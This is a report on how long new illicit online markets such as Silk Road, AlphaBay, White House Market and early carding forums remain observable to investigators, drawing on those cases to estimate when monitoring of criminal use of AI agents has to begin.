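# How long new illicit online markets can be observed, and when monitoring of AI agent misuse must be in place

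## What is being measured: the time from first public activity to loss of view

Illicit online markets are the websites, forums and chat groups through which people trade stolen card numbers, drugs, hacking tools and other illegal goods and services. A new market has to advertise for customers, so founders tend to begin where strangers can see them. They also tend to be careless at that stage. Police built two of the best-known cases in this field partly on things the founder wrote or sent around the time his market opened, years before investigators identified him.

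One of the two was AlphaBay, which the FBI estimated was about ten times the size of its predecessor, Silk Road. In December 2014, AlphaBay's welcome email to new users included the private email address of its founder, Alexandre Cazes, in the header. Investigators learned of this only in December 2016, according to the criminal complaint quoted by The Daily Beast. A copy of the email therefore had to survive for two years before they could use it. Cazes had used the same address and nicknames elsewhere on the web, according to Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup*, and Thai police arrested him in July 2017.

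If carelessness of this sort is the best chance of identifying the people behind a new kind of crime, it matters how long that chance lasts. It now matters for AI agents too, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Criminals are beginning to work with them, though Europol, the EU's police agency, still called this "a developing driver for crime" in *The evolving threat landscape* (2026). Anyone who wants a record of the first offenders' mistakes must record them as they happen. Monitoring also has a lead time, the time from the decision to build it to the first usable records, so the length of the open period sets a deadline for that decision.

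In this report, an illicit ecosystem is all the sellers, buyers, tools, meeting places and payment channels that sustain one kind of online crime. Attribution means linking an act or an online account to a real person or group. A trace is any record that can help with attribution, such as a post, a payment, an email address or a server log.

### The markets and the new tool

A carding forum is a discussion site where members trade stolen payment card data and related services. According to *Underground abraCARDabra* (2017), on the security blog Bentham's Gaze, thieves first get card details by phishing (tricking people into handing them over), skimming (copying cards at a terminal) or hacking. The people who then sell the data, check that the cards still work and turn them into money find one another on the forums. Outsiders can get in too, and *All Your Cards Are Belong To Us* (2016) found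 25 active forums and collected the posts of five of them over three months, enough to study prices, sellers and reputations.

A darknet market is a shopping site for illegal goods that customers reach through an anonymity network such as Tor and pay in cryptocurrency. The first modern one, Silk Road, opened in 2011. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) describes these markets as working much like eBay. Vendors post listings, buyers order and leave reviews, and the money usually stays in escrow until the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived. Escrow also makes exit scams possible, in which operators close the site and disappear with the money they hold for users.

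Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In ransomware-as-a-service (RaaS), developers lend this software to partners, called affiliates, for a share of the ransoms. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA) report in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023) that an affiliate typically gets a web portal that produces customised copies of the software, often a channel for negotiating with the victim, and a site for publishing stolen data if the victim refuses to pay. The affiliate breaks into the victim's systems. After an attack on Royal Mail, the group LockBit denied responsibility until it worked out which of its affiliates was behind it.

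An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, though definitions vary. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Each had to work with minimal oversight, break a broad goal into steps, use tools to change things as well as converse, and handle vague instructions across different tasks. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) contrasts a language model that can describe an investment strategy with an agent that can place the trades. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most agents are still not fully autonomous. In crime, a person must act on a chatbot's harmful answer, whereas an agent can break into a website itself.

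Agents also leave a trace that carding forums did not, in provider logs, which are an AI company's records of what users ask its hosted models to do. These logs do not exist for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider seeing how they are used. Since an agent is a tool, the counterpart to a carding forum is the trade around agents, such as the trade in hacking agents or in models with their safeguards removed.

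### What attribution is for

The most obvious use of suspects' names is to arrest them. But the FBI can make few arrests in places that refuse to cooperate, and the NCSC and NCA say that ordinary criminal justice outcomes are hard to achieve there. Sanctions against individuals are one alternative, and they also require names. In February 2023, the UK and the US sanctioned seven Russians linked to the Conti and Trickbot ransomware group.

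Authorities can disrupt a criminal group before they publicly name its leader. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that British and American authorities seized LockBit's websites in early 2024 and used them to hand out free decryption tools, nearly three months before they named the group's leader. He had offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity, according to The Record. An earlier ransomware brand, DarkSide, collapsed after police found the wallet of the affiliate who had attacked the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel in the US, and seized the cryptocurrency in it.

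Warning requires even less information. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, from the newsletter Attack Surface AI, gives the example of a government that learns that one model turns up in many attacks. It could require stronger safeguards on the model without knowing who any of the attackers were. The same loss of view can therefore end one use of monitoring but not another. A forum that outsiders can read, but whose members are all careful about their identities, is still a source of warning even though it is close to useless for arrests. Attribution can fail even with a good view. The NCSC and NCA consider it often impossible to attribute a ransomware incident to a single actor, because different people sell the access, write the software and carry out the attack.

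### When the clock starts

The observation window is the time from an ecosystem's first public activity to when outsiders lose most of their view of it. Measuring it requires a rule for dating each end.

The earliest possible starting point is the first public discussion of a market. For Silk Road, this was in January 2011. Newsday, citing the complaint, reported that someone calling himself "altoid" asked on a site for users of magic mushrooms whether anyone had tried Silk Road, then posted a similar message on a Bitcoin forum two days later. The US Department of Justice says the site was created in about January 2011, so for Silk Road, counting from the first discussion or from the site's creation gives about the same start date.

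The first public sale is another possible starting point, but AlphaBay shows that it can be hard to date. The US Department of Justice indictment says the market was created in July 2014, while Lawfare dates the launch to September 2014. *United States of America v. Alexandre Cazes*, a case summary from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), puts the official launch in December. The dates span five months, even though AlphaBay is one of the most thoroughly investigated markets. The July date is the least useful here because outsiders cannot observe work done in private.

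Measurement could also start at the first serious harm, when a problem tends to get attention and money, but that can come very late. The NCSC and NCA credit the criminals behind CryptoLocker with building a workable ransomware business in 2013 by combining strong encryption with cryptocurrency payment. The agencies observed the shift to attacking larger organisations in 2018. Starting in 2018 would leave out five years in which people were learning the trade and making beginners' mistakes.

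It is better to measure from the first public post or sale and to record the date of serious harm separately. The measured period then begins when outsiders could first have observed the market, which is usually earlier than when they did. The FBI team on the Silk Road case made undercover purchases from November 2011, ten months after altoid's posts. An investigator found the first of those posts only in May 2013, according to a press account quoted by Emptywheel.

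### When it stops

A market goes dark when outsiders lose their view of it through vetting, private channels, untraceable payment or deleted records. These changes can happen years apart, and each hides different information.

A forum becomes vetted when operators or existing members start deciding who may enter. Europol describes users leaving large, well-known forums such as BreachForums and XSS for smaller, invitation-only spaces. An undercover officer may still pass the vetting, but casual observers and academics using web crawlers lose access.

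Conversations can move to private channels while a forum or market stays open to the public. Europol finds that forums and markets are increasingly intertwined with end-to-end encrypted messaging, which only the participants can read. Newcomers still arrive through forums and sellers still advertise there, so an outsider may continue to see the advertisements without ever seeing the deals.

Payments can sometimes be observed too. Bitcoin keeps a public ledger of every transfer between addresses. The ledger carries no names, but an investigator who connects an address to a person can follow the money from there. Monero, another cryptocurrency, is designed to hide this trail. When markets began to prefer Monero, *Dark Ending* (Wang, Arief and Hernandez-Castro, 2023) used data collected from the sites themselves instead of from the Bitcoin ledger. Observers can therefore lose sight of a market's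 payments while still being able to see its site. Using Monero does not always keep a seller hidden, however. MuckRock, a news site that investigated one such market with WIRED in 2021, described the case of an alleged cocaine vendor in Las Vegas who took payment in Monero. Prosecutors say that he exchanged the proceeds for a dollar-linked coin and then for cash, and that one transaction of about $37,000 triggered an automatic report to the authorities, which led agents to his accounts.

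Unlike the other causes of loss of view, deletion can also remove records of earlier activity. If a market introduces vetting in its fifth year, the first four years stay on record unless someone deletes them. Europol reports that market administrators now plan their shutdowns in advance, with coordinated deletion, and that internet companies often hold data so briefly that it is gone by the time police ask for it. The main protection against deletion is copies held by other people. Altoid deleted a message containing his address, rossulbricht@gmail.com, but another user had quoted it in a reply, and the reply was still there in 2013. The window measures only how long people go on leaving traces in view, not how long those traces last.

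Because there are four possible end dates, deciding when observers have lost "most of their view" takes judgement. Researchers who study prices can keep working for quite a while after messaging is encrypted, but investigators who hope to make arrests may lose the information they need on the day the payment method changes. For planning, the relevant date is the earliest one on which observers lose the traces they meant to collect.

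### Why a closed site does not end the window

None of the four end dates is the closure of a site, because trade moves to other markets when a site closes. This is so even though closures are the easiest events to date and the ones that make the news. ElBahrawy and colleagues used the Bitcoin ledger to follow 31 darknet markets from 2011 to 2019, including 24 that closed unexpectedly. Total trading volume dropped after each of these closures and recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three. Five days after a closure, the number of returning users active on another market had reached 85% of the number expected without the closure. On average, about two thirds of those who moved went to the same market, usually the one with the most trade.

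The pattern continued after the study period. In June 2025 police from several European countries took down Archetyp, a drug market with more than 600,000 users, and two other large markets shut soon afterwards. In July a new market called BlackOps opened with 41,942 listings, and by the end of November Europol counted 63,979.

Ricaldi, Allodi and colleagues (2026) make the same point using site content in *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web*. They sorted six years of snapshots from 25,065 dark web sites into 55 topics and found a median topic lifespan of 75 months. This looks like a minimum, since the collection ran for only about that long, from January 2020 to January 2026. The snapshots came only from publicly accessible pages, so people kept discussing these topics where outsiders could read them.

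A single data source may not distinguish an ecosystem that is shrinking from one that is moving out of view. ElBahrawy and colleagues saw total volume begin to fall at the end of 2018, but a Bitcoin ledger alone cannot show whether people were trading less or had started paying in something else. Telling these apart takes a second source, such as listings or forum posts.

### One market, several answers

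White House Market shows how much these choices affect the measured time. It sold mainly drugs, and its operators were stricter about security than most. Wang and colleagues date its launch to August 2019. It stopped accepting new vendors on 2 May 2021. Its administrator announced on 1 October that he was retiring, and the site went offline on 12 October.

Sources disagree even on when White House Market launched. *Dark web marketplace White House Market shuts down* (The Record, 2021) gives October 2019, and *Dark web marketplace White House announces end to its operations* (Paganini, 2021) gives February 2019. MuckRock, like Wang and colleagues, gives August 2019, the date used here. The table counts whole calendar months from each of the three dates.

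| Event taken as the end | Date | Months from February 2019 | Months from August 2019 | Months from October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in Monero only | From launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No new vendors | 2 May 2021 | 27 | 21 | 19 |
| Retirement announced | 1 October 2021 | 32 | 26 | 24 |
| Site offline | 12 October 2021 | 32 | 26 | 24 |
| Forum threads about the market still readable | 14 August 2022 | at least 42 | at least 36 | at least 34 |

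Counting from the August start, the same market was observable for 0, 21, 26 or at least 36 months, depending on the end date chosen. That choice can change the result by years, while the disagreement over the launch date changes most of these figures by only a few months.

Zero months is too low, because although Monero hid the payment trail from the first day, anyone who registered could see the listings, vendors' names and reviews. Twenty-one months is also too low, though it has a better basis, since Wang and colleagues read a stop on new vendors as a sign that a market's operators want a closed community. Outsiders could still see the site after that stop. Buyers could open accounts until the retirement notice, and Wang and colleagues took all 21 of their weekly snapshots between 17 May and 11 October 2021, when the market was already closed to new vendors.

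The last row of the table concerns Dread, a dark web discussion site modelled on Reddit, where users talked about the markets. Wang and colleagues collected 8,793 Dread threads about White House Market ten months after the market disappeared. The threads preserve what people wrote while the market was running, but they do not extend the period in which its trading could be observed.

That leaves 26 months, ending in a closure, which by the definition does not count as going dark. White House Market should therefore be entered as "at least 26 months". Statisticians call this a censored case, because the end being measured has not happened and only a minimum is known. The market's users also remained in view after it closed. The administrator recommended two other markets, Versus and Monopoly, in a farewell message, and Wang and colleagues could see the discussion on Dread shift to a third,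 Dark0de Reborn.

Versus also launched in August 2019 but, unlike White House Market, it became invitation-only, on 5 May 2022. Seventeen days later, after talk of a security breach, its operators announced that they were closing it. The time from launch to loss of view is therefore 33 months, whether it ends at the vetting date or the closure date.

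## Which early traces identify people, and how long each lasts

The traces that exposed the founders of Silk Road and AlphaBay survived for about two years before investigators read them. A forum post or a Bitcoin payment can stay readable for a decade, but a lead on a server can become useless within weeks. How early monitoring must start therefore depends on which traces it needs to capture.

### Promotional posts and a reused nickname

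*The incredibly simple story of how the gov't Googled Ross Ulbricht* (2015) reports the testimony of Gary Alford, a US tax (IRS) agent who was working with drug investigators on Silk Road. Alford guessed that the founder had advertised the site on the ordinary web, so he searched Google for "Silk Road" and ".onion", the ending of Tor addresses, limiting the results to pages from before 31 January 2011. He found a thread on the forum Bitcoin Talk called "A Heroin Store", which quoted altoid's post of 29 January 2011 pointing readers to instructions for reaching Silk Road.

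Alford then read altoid's other posts. In one from 11 October 2011, altoid advertised for an "IT pro" to join a start-up and told applicants to write to "rossulbricht at gmail dot com", Courthouse News reported from the trial. The post looked like an ordinary job advert, but the nickname linked it to the January post, which contained no name.

Alford's testimony dates his search to June 2013, while the press account quoted by Emptywheel dates it to May. Either way, he searched about 28 months after altoid's first post, which the Daily Dot dates to 27 January 2011, and about 20 months after the job advert.

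Forum owners hold posts like these, and search engines and other users may hold copies. The posts last until someone deletes them. Accounts differ on which post altoid deleted. Alford testified that it was the one from 29 January, while Business Insider's *How an IRS agent discovered the identity of the Silk Road kingpin* says it was the one with the email address. The testimony is probably more reliable, but in both accounts the deleted post was needed to identify altoid and survived only because another user had quoted it.

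Alford put Ulbricht into a database of suspects in early June, but this did not prompt the other investigators to act. The Homeland Security agent who had been investigating Silk Road since mid-2011 heard the name only in September. Meanwhile, according to the appeal court's opinion in *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (Lynch, 2017), investigators in Maryland had pursued and dropped two other men. Agents arrested Ulbricht in a San Francisco library on 1 October 2013, and a jury convicted him in February 2015.

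Ulbricht's Gmail account helped to prove the case against him. An agent obtained warrants for it and for his Facebook account a week after his arrest. The Gmail account held Amazon receipts for an air filter and a laptop, both of which were also listed in Silk Road's expense spreadsheet. It also held an itinerary for a journey on 15 November 2011, and Silk Road's operator, who called himself Dread Pirate Roberts, had told a contact on 30 October that he would be travelling soon.

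### An email address sent to every new user

In December 2014, AlphaBay's welcome email to new users included Alexandre Cazes's private email address. He could not erase it by deleting a post, because each recipient had a copy and the recipient's email company probably did too. Investigators needed only one copy, and they learned of the address 24 months later.

The address was useful because Cazes also used it outside AlphaBay. Lawfare lists the nicknames "Alpha02" and "Admin" and a company called EBX Technologies among the other identifiers that tied him to the site. A reused name identifies a person if it appears anywhere with their real identity. That trace lasts as long as the older site keeps its pages, which the person may have forgotten.

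Prosecutors in California indicted Cazes on 1 June 2017, and Thai police arrested him on 5 July, about seven months after investigators learned of the address. He died in custody a week later. According to DEA's *AlphaBay, The Largest Online ‘dark Market,’ Shut Down* (2017), prosecutors filed a civil forfeiture complaint against his property on 19 July. Much of the public account of how investigators found him comes from that complaint and was never tested in a criminal trial.

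### Encryption keys

When a darknet market closes, its sellers can lose their reputations, which are attached to usernames that somebody else may register first on the next site. Many sellers solve this with PGP, an encryption program that gives each user a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. A seller who can read messages encrypted with the old public key is therefore almost certainly the same seller, even under a new username.

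Booij, Verburgh and colleagues (2021), in *Get Rich or Keep Tryin’*, used these keys to follow sellers from site to site. They extracted 21,544 public keys from copies of more than 90 markets made between 2011 and 2015. They matched the keys with buyers' reviews from seven large markets, treating reviews as a minimum count of sales. This left 2,925 keys with a sales history. One seller used the same key under four names, appearing as Topdrugs on two markets in February 2014 and under three other names on two more markets by December.

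A statistical model sorted the careers by how their sales developed over time. About 80% lasted four months on average and brought in little money. Another 507 sellers lasted 539 days on average. The top 50, or about 2%, lasted about as long. Booij and colleagues credit them with at least 31% of all revenue, but the averages they give for each group imply a share nearer 26%. The median top career lasted 434 days, or about 14 months, although they describe these careers as lasting years.

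Someone who starts collecting traces late will therefore miss most sellers but still find many of the important ones. An observer who arrives a year after a market opens will miss nearly everyone who tried it briefly in the first months. The largest sellers will often still be there, using the same key, although the posts they made as beginners may be gone.

The method is biased towards experienced sellers. Two thirds of Silk Road's sellers used PGP keys, rising to about 90% on later markets, and *How Cybersecurity Behaviors affect the Success of Darknet Drug Vendors* (Balakrishnan and Grinberg, 2025) found that on the market Agora, mentioning PGP was mainly a mark of professional sellers. A seller who starts again with a new key also looks like one who quit, so some of the four-month careers were probably longer. Booij and colleagues cite a study of the Dream market's forum after police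 closed the markets AlphaBay and Hansa. It found that about 60% of newly registered sellers had kept their identity, and only two thirds of those had kept the exact name and key.

A PGP key connects accounts to one another but rarely to a person. Only 27 of the keys that Booij and colleagues found dated from before 2011, which suggests that sellers made their keys for this trade and did not use them in ordinary email. A key becomes strong evidence once police find its private half, as they did when they found Dread Pirate Roberts's on Ulbricht's laptop. Ulbricht had never changed the key, so it tied him to everything he had signed with it. Public keys appear on sellers' profile pages, which vanish when a market closes, so investigators who need the keys later depend on someone having copied the pages.

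### Payments

Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, is the most durable of these traces. Everyone who runs the full Bitcoin software keeps a copy, so no market operator can delete it. Working out who controls each address is difficult.

Analysts usually begin by grouping addresses. If one payment draws on coins from several addresses, the payer normally needed the private keys to all of them, so an analyst can treat them as one wallet. For *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), the computer scientist Sarah Meiklejohn and her colleagues made small payments to exchanges, shops and other services to learn some of the addresses each one used, then applied that service's name to all the addresses in the same group. When payments led to an exchange, police could ask the company who owned the account.

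Since then, both tracing payments and hiding them have improved. The forfeiture complaint quoted by Lawfare attributes 4,023,480 transactions between May 2015 and February 2017 to AlphaBay's addresses, with about $450 million in deposits. But AlphaBay also offered mixers, services that combine and split many users' coins to hide where they came from. When several people pay together in one transaction, the rule about shared control wrongly treats their addresses as belonging to one person. Some markets later moved to Monero.

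In the Silk Road case, investigators used payments to confirm a suspect they already had. Agents seized about $18 million in bitcoin from Ulbricht's laptop and traced about 89% of it to Silk Road's servers in Iceland. An expert also connected wallets on the laptop to payments Ulbricht had made in 2013 to a user called "redandwhite" for five murders, none of which seems to have happened. The ledger entries for those payments had not changed by May 2023, when prosecutors unsealed an indictment of a man they say was redandwhite (IRS, 2023). Police had arrested him before then, so finding him took less than the ten years between payment and indictment.

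The ledger is permanent, but knowledge of which addresses belong to a market can be lost. The easiest way to learn the addresses is to buy something while the market is open. An observer who makes test purchases early and records the addresses can leave the tracing for later, when methods may be better.

### Servers, connection logs and private messages

Tor hides the location of a website's server only if the operator has configured everything on it correctly. *Declaration of Christopher Tarbell* (Tarbell, 2014), the sworn account of the FBI's lead agent on the Silk Road case, states that in early June 2013 he and a colleague typed entries into the site's login page and examined the data that came back. Some of the data contained an internet address that did not belong to Tor, and that address led to a data centre in Iceland.

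A server address leaked by mistake can quickly stop being useful to investigators. Ulbricht's work log records such leaks on several dates in spring 2013. After an attack in March, he concluded that someone knew the server's real address, and he moved the site. In early May he leaked another server's address and replaced that server too. An investigator who noted one of these addresses and checked it a month later might have found nothing.

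The FBI lost time in this way. On 28 February 2013 it asked Iceland for help with another server at the same data centre. The traffic data arrived only in May, when the server was almost idle and no longer seemed to host a website. Tarbell thought it had become a private relay for reaching Silk Road, but the data did not lead him to the site's real server. In its next request, on 12 June, the FBI asked for routing records from the previous 90 days. Data centres, hosting firms and internet providers hold such connection records and decide how long to keep them, as AI companies do with provider logs.

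Outsiders cannot read private messages until someone seizes, leaks or takes over the server or device that stores them. Icelandic police copied the Silk Road server on 23 July 2013, and the copy included messages between users and records of sales. It also led the FBI to backup servers it had not known about. Ulbricht had saved thousands of pages of chats with his staff on his laptop. If he had deleted them, investigators would have had to rely on the server and whatever the other participants had kept.

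Sellers can leak such records too. In March 2013 a Silk Road seller threatened to publish thousands of customers' and sellers' usernames and addresses unless he got money he was owed. Police can also collect messages as people write them. Dutch police secretly ran Hansa from 20 June 2017. AlphaBay closed two weeks later, and users who moved from there to Hansa were signing up to a site under police control.

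### Informants and writing style

People who work for a market know things that no archive holds. On Silk Road, agents identified low-level administrators, got them to cooperate and took over their accounts. One agent used the account "Cirrus", which had belonged to a member of the support staff, to chat with Ross Ulbricht, who ran the site as Dread Pirate Roberts. On the day of the arrest, the agent asked Ulbricht to look at some messages on the site so that he would be logged in as its operator when agents seized his laptop.

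But staff often know one another only by nickname. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* (2015) says that the Baltimore task force knew Dread Pirate Roberts only by that name until the day he was arrested, though one of its agents, Carl Force, had been in contact with him for months. In April 2013 Force tried to blackmail Roberts by threatening to reveal his identity, but named the wrong man. Force later pleaded guilty to extortion and other crimes.

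A founder's friends from before the market opened can be better sources. Richard Bates, who had helped Ulbricht with programming, knew from the start who had created Silk Road. In December 2011 Ulbricht told a colleague that two people knew, and that he had convinced both that he had sold the site. Bates testified at the trial, more than three years later. Such a friend's knowledge can last a long time, but it can also be out of date or, as here, partly false because the founder lied.

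Writing style can help investigators narrow a list of suspects. Analysts compare spelling, punctuation and favourite phrases in anonymous posts with text by known people. They need enough writing from both, and a match on style alone is usually too weak to identify anyone. The posts remain useful for as long as someone has a copy. Personal details tend to be more specific than style. On 26 January 2012 Dread Pirate Roberts told a colleague that he had been running around beaches and jungles, and at about the same time Ulbricht was telling his Facebook friends that he was in Thailand.

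### Is it enough to collect early and analyse later?

If investigators can still identify people from old traces, a monitoring programme could save everything from the start and leave most of the analysis until later. The table shows how long the main traces in the two cases existed before anyone examined them.

| Trace | Made | Read by investigators | Gap in months | Why it was still usable, or was not |
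|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altoid's first posts about Silk Road | 27 and 29 January 2011 | Late May or June 2013 | About 28 | Forums and a user's quotation preserved them |
| Job advert with Ulbricht's address | 11 October 2011 | About early June 2013 | About 20 | A post or a quotation of it remained online |
| Chat about travelling soon | 30 October 2011 | After 1 October 2013 | At least 23 | Ulbricht had saved it |
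| AlphaBay's welcome email | December 2014 | December 2016 | 24 | At least one copy survived |
| Traffic at the other Iceland server | Around February 2013 | May 2013 | About 3 | The server was almost idle by then |

The four long gaps support the idea, since a delay of two years did not stop investigators from naming the founder once somebody had a copy. Investigators were lucky, though, that the copies survived without a monitoring programme. With systematic collection, they would not have had to depend on a stranger's quotation or an old email that nobody had deleted.

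Both posts that Alford needed were online by mid-October 2011, when Silk Road was about nine months old. If someone had made his search then, investigators could have had Ulbricht's name some 20 months earlier. The site's sellers sold about $183 million worth of drugs over its lifetime, presumably much of it after that date. So late analysis can still identify a person, but it does nothing to limit the harm in the meantime.

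Investigators cannot collect connection records first and analyse them later. Nobody can save the traffic of every server in the world, so an investigator has to know which server matters before asking a company for its records. In Iceland, the FBI had a lead and still lost it while the request was being processed. Early collection matters more than early analysis for posts, emails, public keys and payment addresses, but connection records and live chats require enough early analysis to know where to collect.

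### Late mistakes and unsolved cases

Founders and sellers can still make identifying mistakes long after a market opens. Silk Road was more than two years old when its login page revealed the server's address. That same month, according to the criminal complaint cited in Krebs on Security (2013), Ulbricht appears to have managed the site from an internet café 500 feet from where he was staying. When Thai police reached Cazes, he was logged in to AlphaBay as "Admin" on an unencrypted laptop, trying to restart the site after police had knocked it offline. Several AlphaBay sellers revealed their locations by mailing goods to undercover buyers between May 2016 and June 2017, at least 17 months after the site opened. Monitoring that starts late can still catch people, especially those who must keep sending parcels.

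Early traces look decisive partly because the cases that become public are mostly those in which police identified the founder, and a court file explains how. A founder who chose a new nickname and never attached a personal address to it leaves no such file. Booij and colleagues had copies of more than 90 markets, and two well-documented founders, Ulbricht and Cazes, are too few to show how many of the others left a usable trace in their first year. The share could be high, or these two could have been unusually careless.

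Even a court file may not identify the trace that first led investigators to a server. Schneier on Security's *How Did the Feds Identity Dread Pirate Roberts?* reports security researcher Nicholas Weaver's objection to the FBI's account of the login page. According to Weaver, the server's logs show that agents contacted its address directly and got a configuration page, which would mean that they already had the address from another source. His objection concerns only the server and does not affect the account of Alford's search.

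These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often early collection succeeds, but they do give a minimum for how long to keep the collected material. A programme that deleted its copies after two years would have discarded altoid's first posts about four months before Alford looked for them.

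## Carding forums: about three years in the open, then language barriers, vetting and automated shops

Silk Road and AlphaBay were single sites, but the older trade in stolen cards ran across several forums that overlapped and replaced one another. Its history is therefore a better guide to when outsiders can no longer observe an entire illicit trade.

The best-documented starting point is CarderPlanet, which opened in May 2001, according to *Data Breaches* by Peretti, one of the prosecutors in the later cases. Most of its members came from Russia and eastern Europe and wrote in Russian, though a good part of the forum was in English. By August 2004 it had more than 7,000 members. Its leaders seem to have enjoyed the attention. They took their titles from the mafia, with a Godfather and up to five Dons under him, and one of them organised a carders' convention in Odessa. In July 2003 the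 Godfather, a Ukrainian named Dmitry Golubov who went by "Script", described the hierarchy in an online post. Prosecutors later attached the post to a court filing, the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Roman Vega* (2013).

Shadowcrew opened in 2002 and had about 4,000 members when it closed in October 2004. Its three alleged administrators lived in Arizona, New Jersey and Moscow, according to the US Department of Justice's *Nineteen Individuals Indicted in Internet ‘Carding’ Conspiracy* (2004).

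### Why Shadowcrew's structure exposed its members

Buyers of stolen goods from strangers cannot go to court when a seller cheats them, so a forum needs another way to establish trust. Shadowcrew did this by giving members different roles. A few administrators ran the site and decided who could join. Moderators each looked after a section on a subject or region they knew. Reviewers tested what members wanted to sell, such as a batch of card numbers or a forged driving licence, and wrote up the results. Members who received a favourable review became vendors and could advertise. The rest were general members, who came to buy or learn.

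The system only works if a vendor keeps the same nickname, so successful vendors built up long records under one name. Buyers left records too, because forums of this period urged them to post feedback on a vendor's page, according to SecurityWeek's *Remaining Stealthy in the Underground is Becoming Ever Simpler*. Anyone who posted feedback showed the whole forum that he had bought stolen cards.

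Senior members could see much more. Members sent private messages through the website, so whoever controlled the server could read them. Administrators could also learn members' real identities. When a vendor called "ccsupplier" took money and delivered nothing, one administrator allegedly posted his real name, address and phone numbers, according to the Computer Crime Research Center (2005). An investigator who won over a single senior member could therefore get close to nearly everyone else.

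Shadowcrew was not completely open, since members had to log in and buyers and sellers usually settled the details of a deal by instant message or email. But the site admitted thousands of people, and its strictest checks were on the goods. The Secret Service, the US agency that investigates payment fraud, focused on Shadowcrew because it was among the largest groups operating openly on the web.

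### Operation Firewall

The investigators got their insider by chance. *The hacker who went into the cold* (The EastAfrican, 2010) reports that in July 2003 a New York detective working on car thefts followed a young man into a bank lobby and watched him withdraw hundreds of dollars with one card after another. The man was Albert Gonzalez, a moderator on Shadowcrew, who had data on millions of card accounts on his home computer. To avoid prosecution, he agreed to help the government. *Crime Boards Come Crashing Down* (Zetter, 2007) reports that the Secret Service did not realise at first how valuable he was. Once it did, it quickly sent him back to the forum so that nobody would suspect an arrest.

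Gonzalez then persuaded members to talk through a virtual private network, an encrypted connection that was supposed to keep their conversations secret. The Secret Service ran the network from its New Jersey office, where it recorded what members wrote and tracked their internet addresses. A court had authorised the wiretap, which the Secret Service describes as the first of its kind on an entire computer network. Zetter dates the invitation to join to February 2004, and the Secret Service says its intercepts began in early 2004. The Computer Crime Research Center gives August 2004, which is probably wrong, since the agency that ran the network should know when it started.

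Agents subpoenaed internet providers to find the homes behind the IP addresses, then watched the suspects in person. They saw one man load a bulging deposit bag into his car and drop it off at a bank. The Secret Service could act on the connection records at once because it had created them itself. In the later Silk Road case, by contrast, the FBI lost a lead because the traffic data arrived too late.

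On 26 October 2004, agents raided the homes of Shadowcrew members while they were online for a compulsory 9 pm meeting. The Secret Service counted 28 arrests in eight US states and six other countries. Peretti dates the raids to 25 October and says more than 28 people were searched and arrested. A grand jury indicted 19 people on 28 October.

The operation came close to failing. By March 2004 the hacker Nicolas Jacobsen had broken into T-Mobile and obtained the password of a Secret Service agent who was a customer. In the agent's email he found documents about the operation, including evidence that the agency was monitoring his own chats. Another carder, David Thomas, who was secretly working for the FBI, guessed that Shadowcrew's new administrator was an informant and taunted him about it online.

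Waiting to collect more evidence also let card sales continue. In May 2004, when by its own dates the Secret Service was already intercepting messages, one member sold 115,695 card numbers in a single trade. Relying on Gonzalez was risky too. He and his associates gained access to roughly 180 million card accounts over several years, and he was working for the government for much of that time.

### From launch to infiltration, and from infiltration to arrests

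Peretti gives only the year of Shadowcrew's launch, so the forum was between 7 and 18 months old when police arrested Gonzalez in July 2003. The Computer Crime Research Center mentions a "two-year run", which suggests that Shadowcrew launched in late 2002 and was about 9 months old at the arrest. CarderPlanet was 26 months old at that point.

The raids came 15 months after Gonzalez's arrest and about 8 months after the monitored network started. American Banker's *A Global Trail That Revealed A Cyber-Ring* describes Operation Firewall as an 18-month investigation, which would mean it began around April 2003, before investigators had their insider.

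None of these figures is a good estimate of how long it takes to infiltrate a forum by watching it. Investigators in New Jersey had made little progress on card fraud until a detective on an unrelated case found Gonzalez. If Gonzalez had used a different cash machine that night, the investigators might have waited much longer.

Another arrest shows that an insider's knowledge can become too old to use within five years. Police in Cyprus arrested Roman Vega, a co-founder of CarderPlanet, in February 2003, five months before Gonzalez's arrest. Vega's laptop held chat logs and more than 500,000 stolen card numbers. He began cooperating with prosecutors in New York only after his arraignment there in November 2007, when he had been in custody for nearly five years. He described how CarderPlanet worked and identified associates from photographs, but the US Department of Justice told the court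 that his information was too old to lead to any arrests. By comparison, Altoid's posts about Silk Road were still enough to identify him after 28 months.

### What closed after 2004

CarderPlanet's leaders deliberately moved out of view before the Shadowcrew raids. They closed the forum themselves in the summer of 2004, soon after British police arrested Douglas Havard, one of its senior members. "King Arthur", who was running it by then, wrote in a farewell note that the forum had helped keep the police informed. He said business would go on as before, but the police "will not know where the wind is blowing from".

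After the raids, members founded several new forums, including CardersMarket and the jokingly named International Association for the Advancement of Criminal Activity. By 2006 there were about a dozen. Researchers at the security company Cyota monitored the forums, and Zetter quotes Cyota's Amir Orad as saying that a few large sites had given way to many small ones that were harder to trace and infiltrate. Many of the most serious criminals had left the forums altogether.

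But buyers and sellers still needed to find one another, so the trade did not stay scattered. In August 2006 the administrator of CardersMarket allegedly took over four rival forums and increased CardersMarket's membership to 6,000. In 2007 two of the largest forums together had nearly 20,000 accounts, compared with about 11,000 for CarderPlanet and Shadowcrew in 2004. These totals overstate the number of traders because some people hold several accounts, but they are not evidence that large forums had disappeared.

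The shift to Russian was a more serious problem for American investigators. After the raids, Brian Nagel, who directed investigations at the Secret Service, said the English-speaking side of the trade was in "complete disarray", according to Reuters' *Internet crime shifts to Russia after bust*. But the Russian-speaking side had recovered and seemed to have more members than before. Those members were wary of outsiders, and only a handful of Secret Service agents spoke Russian.

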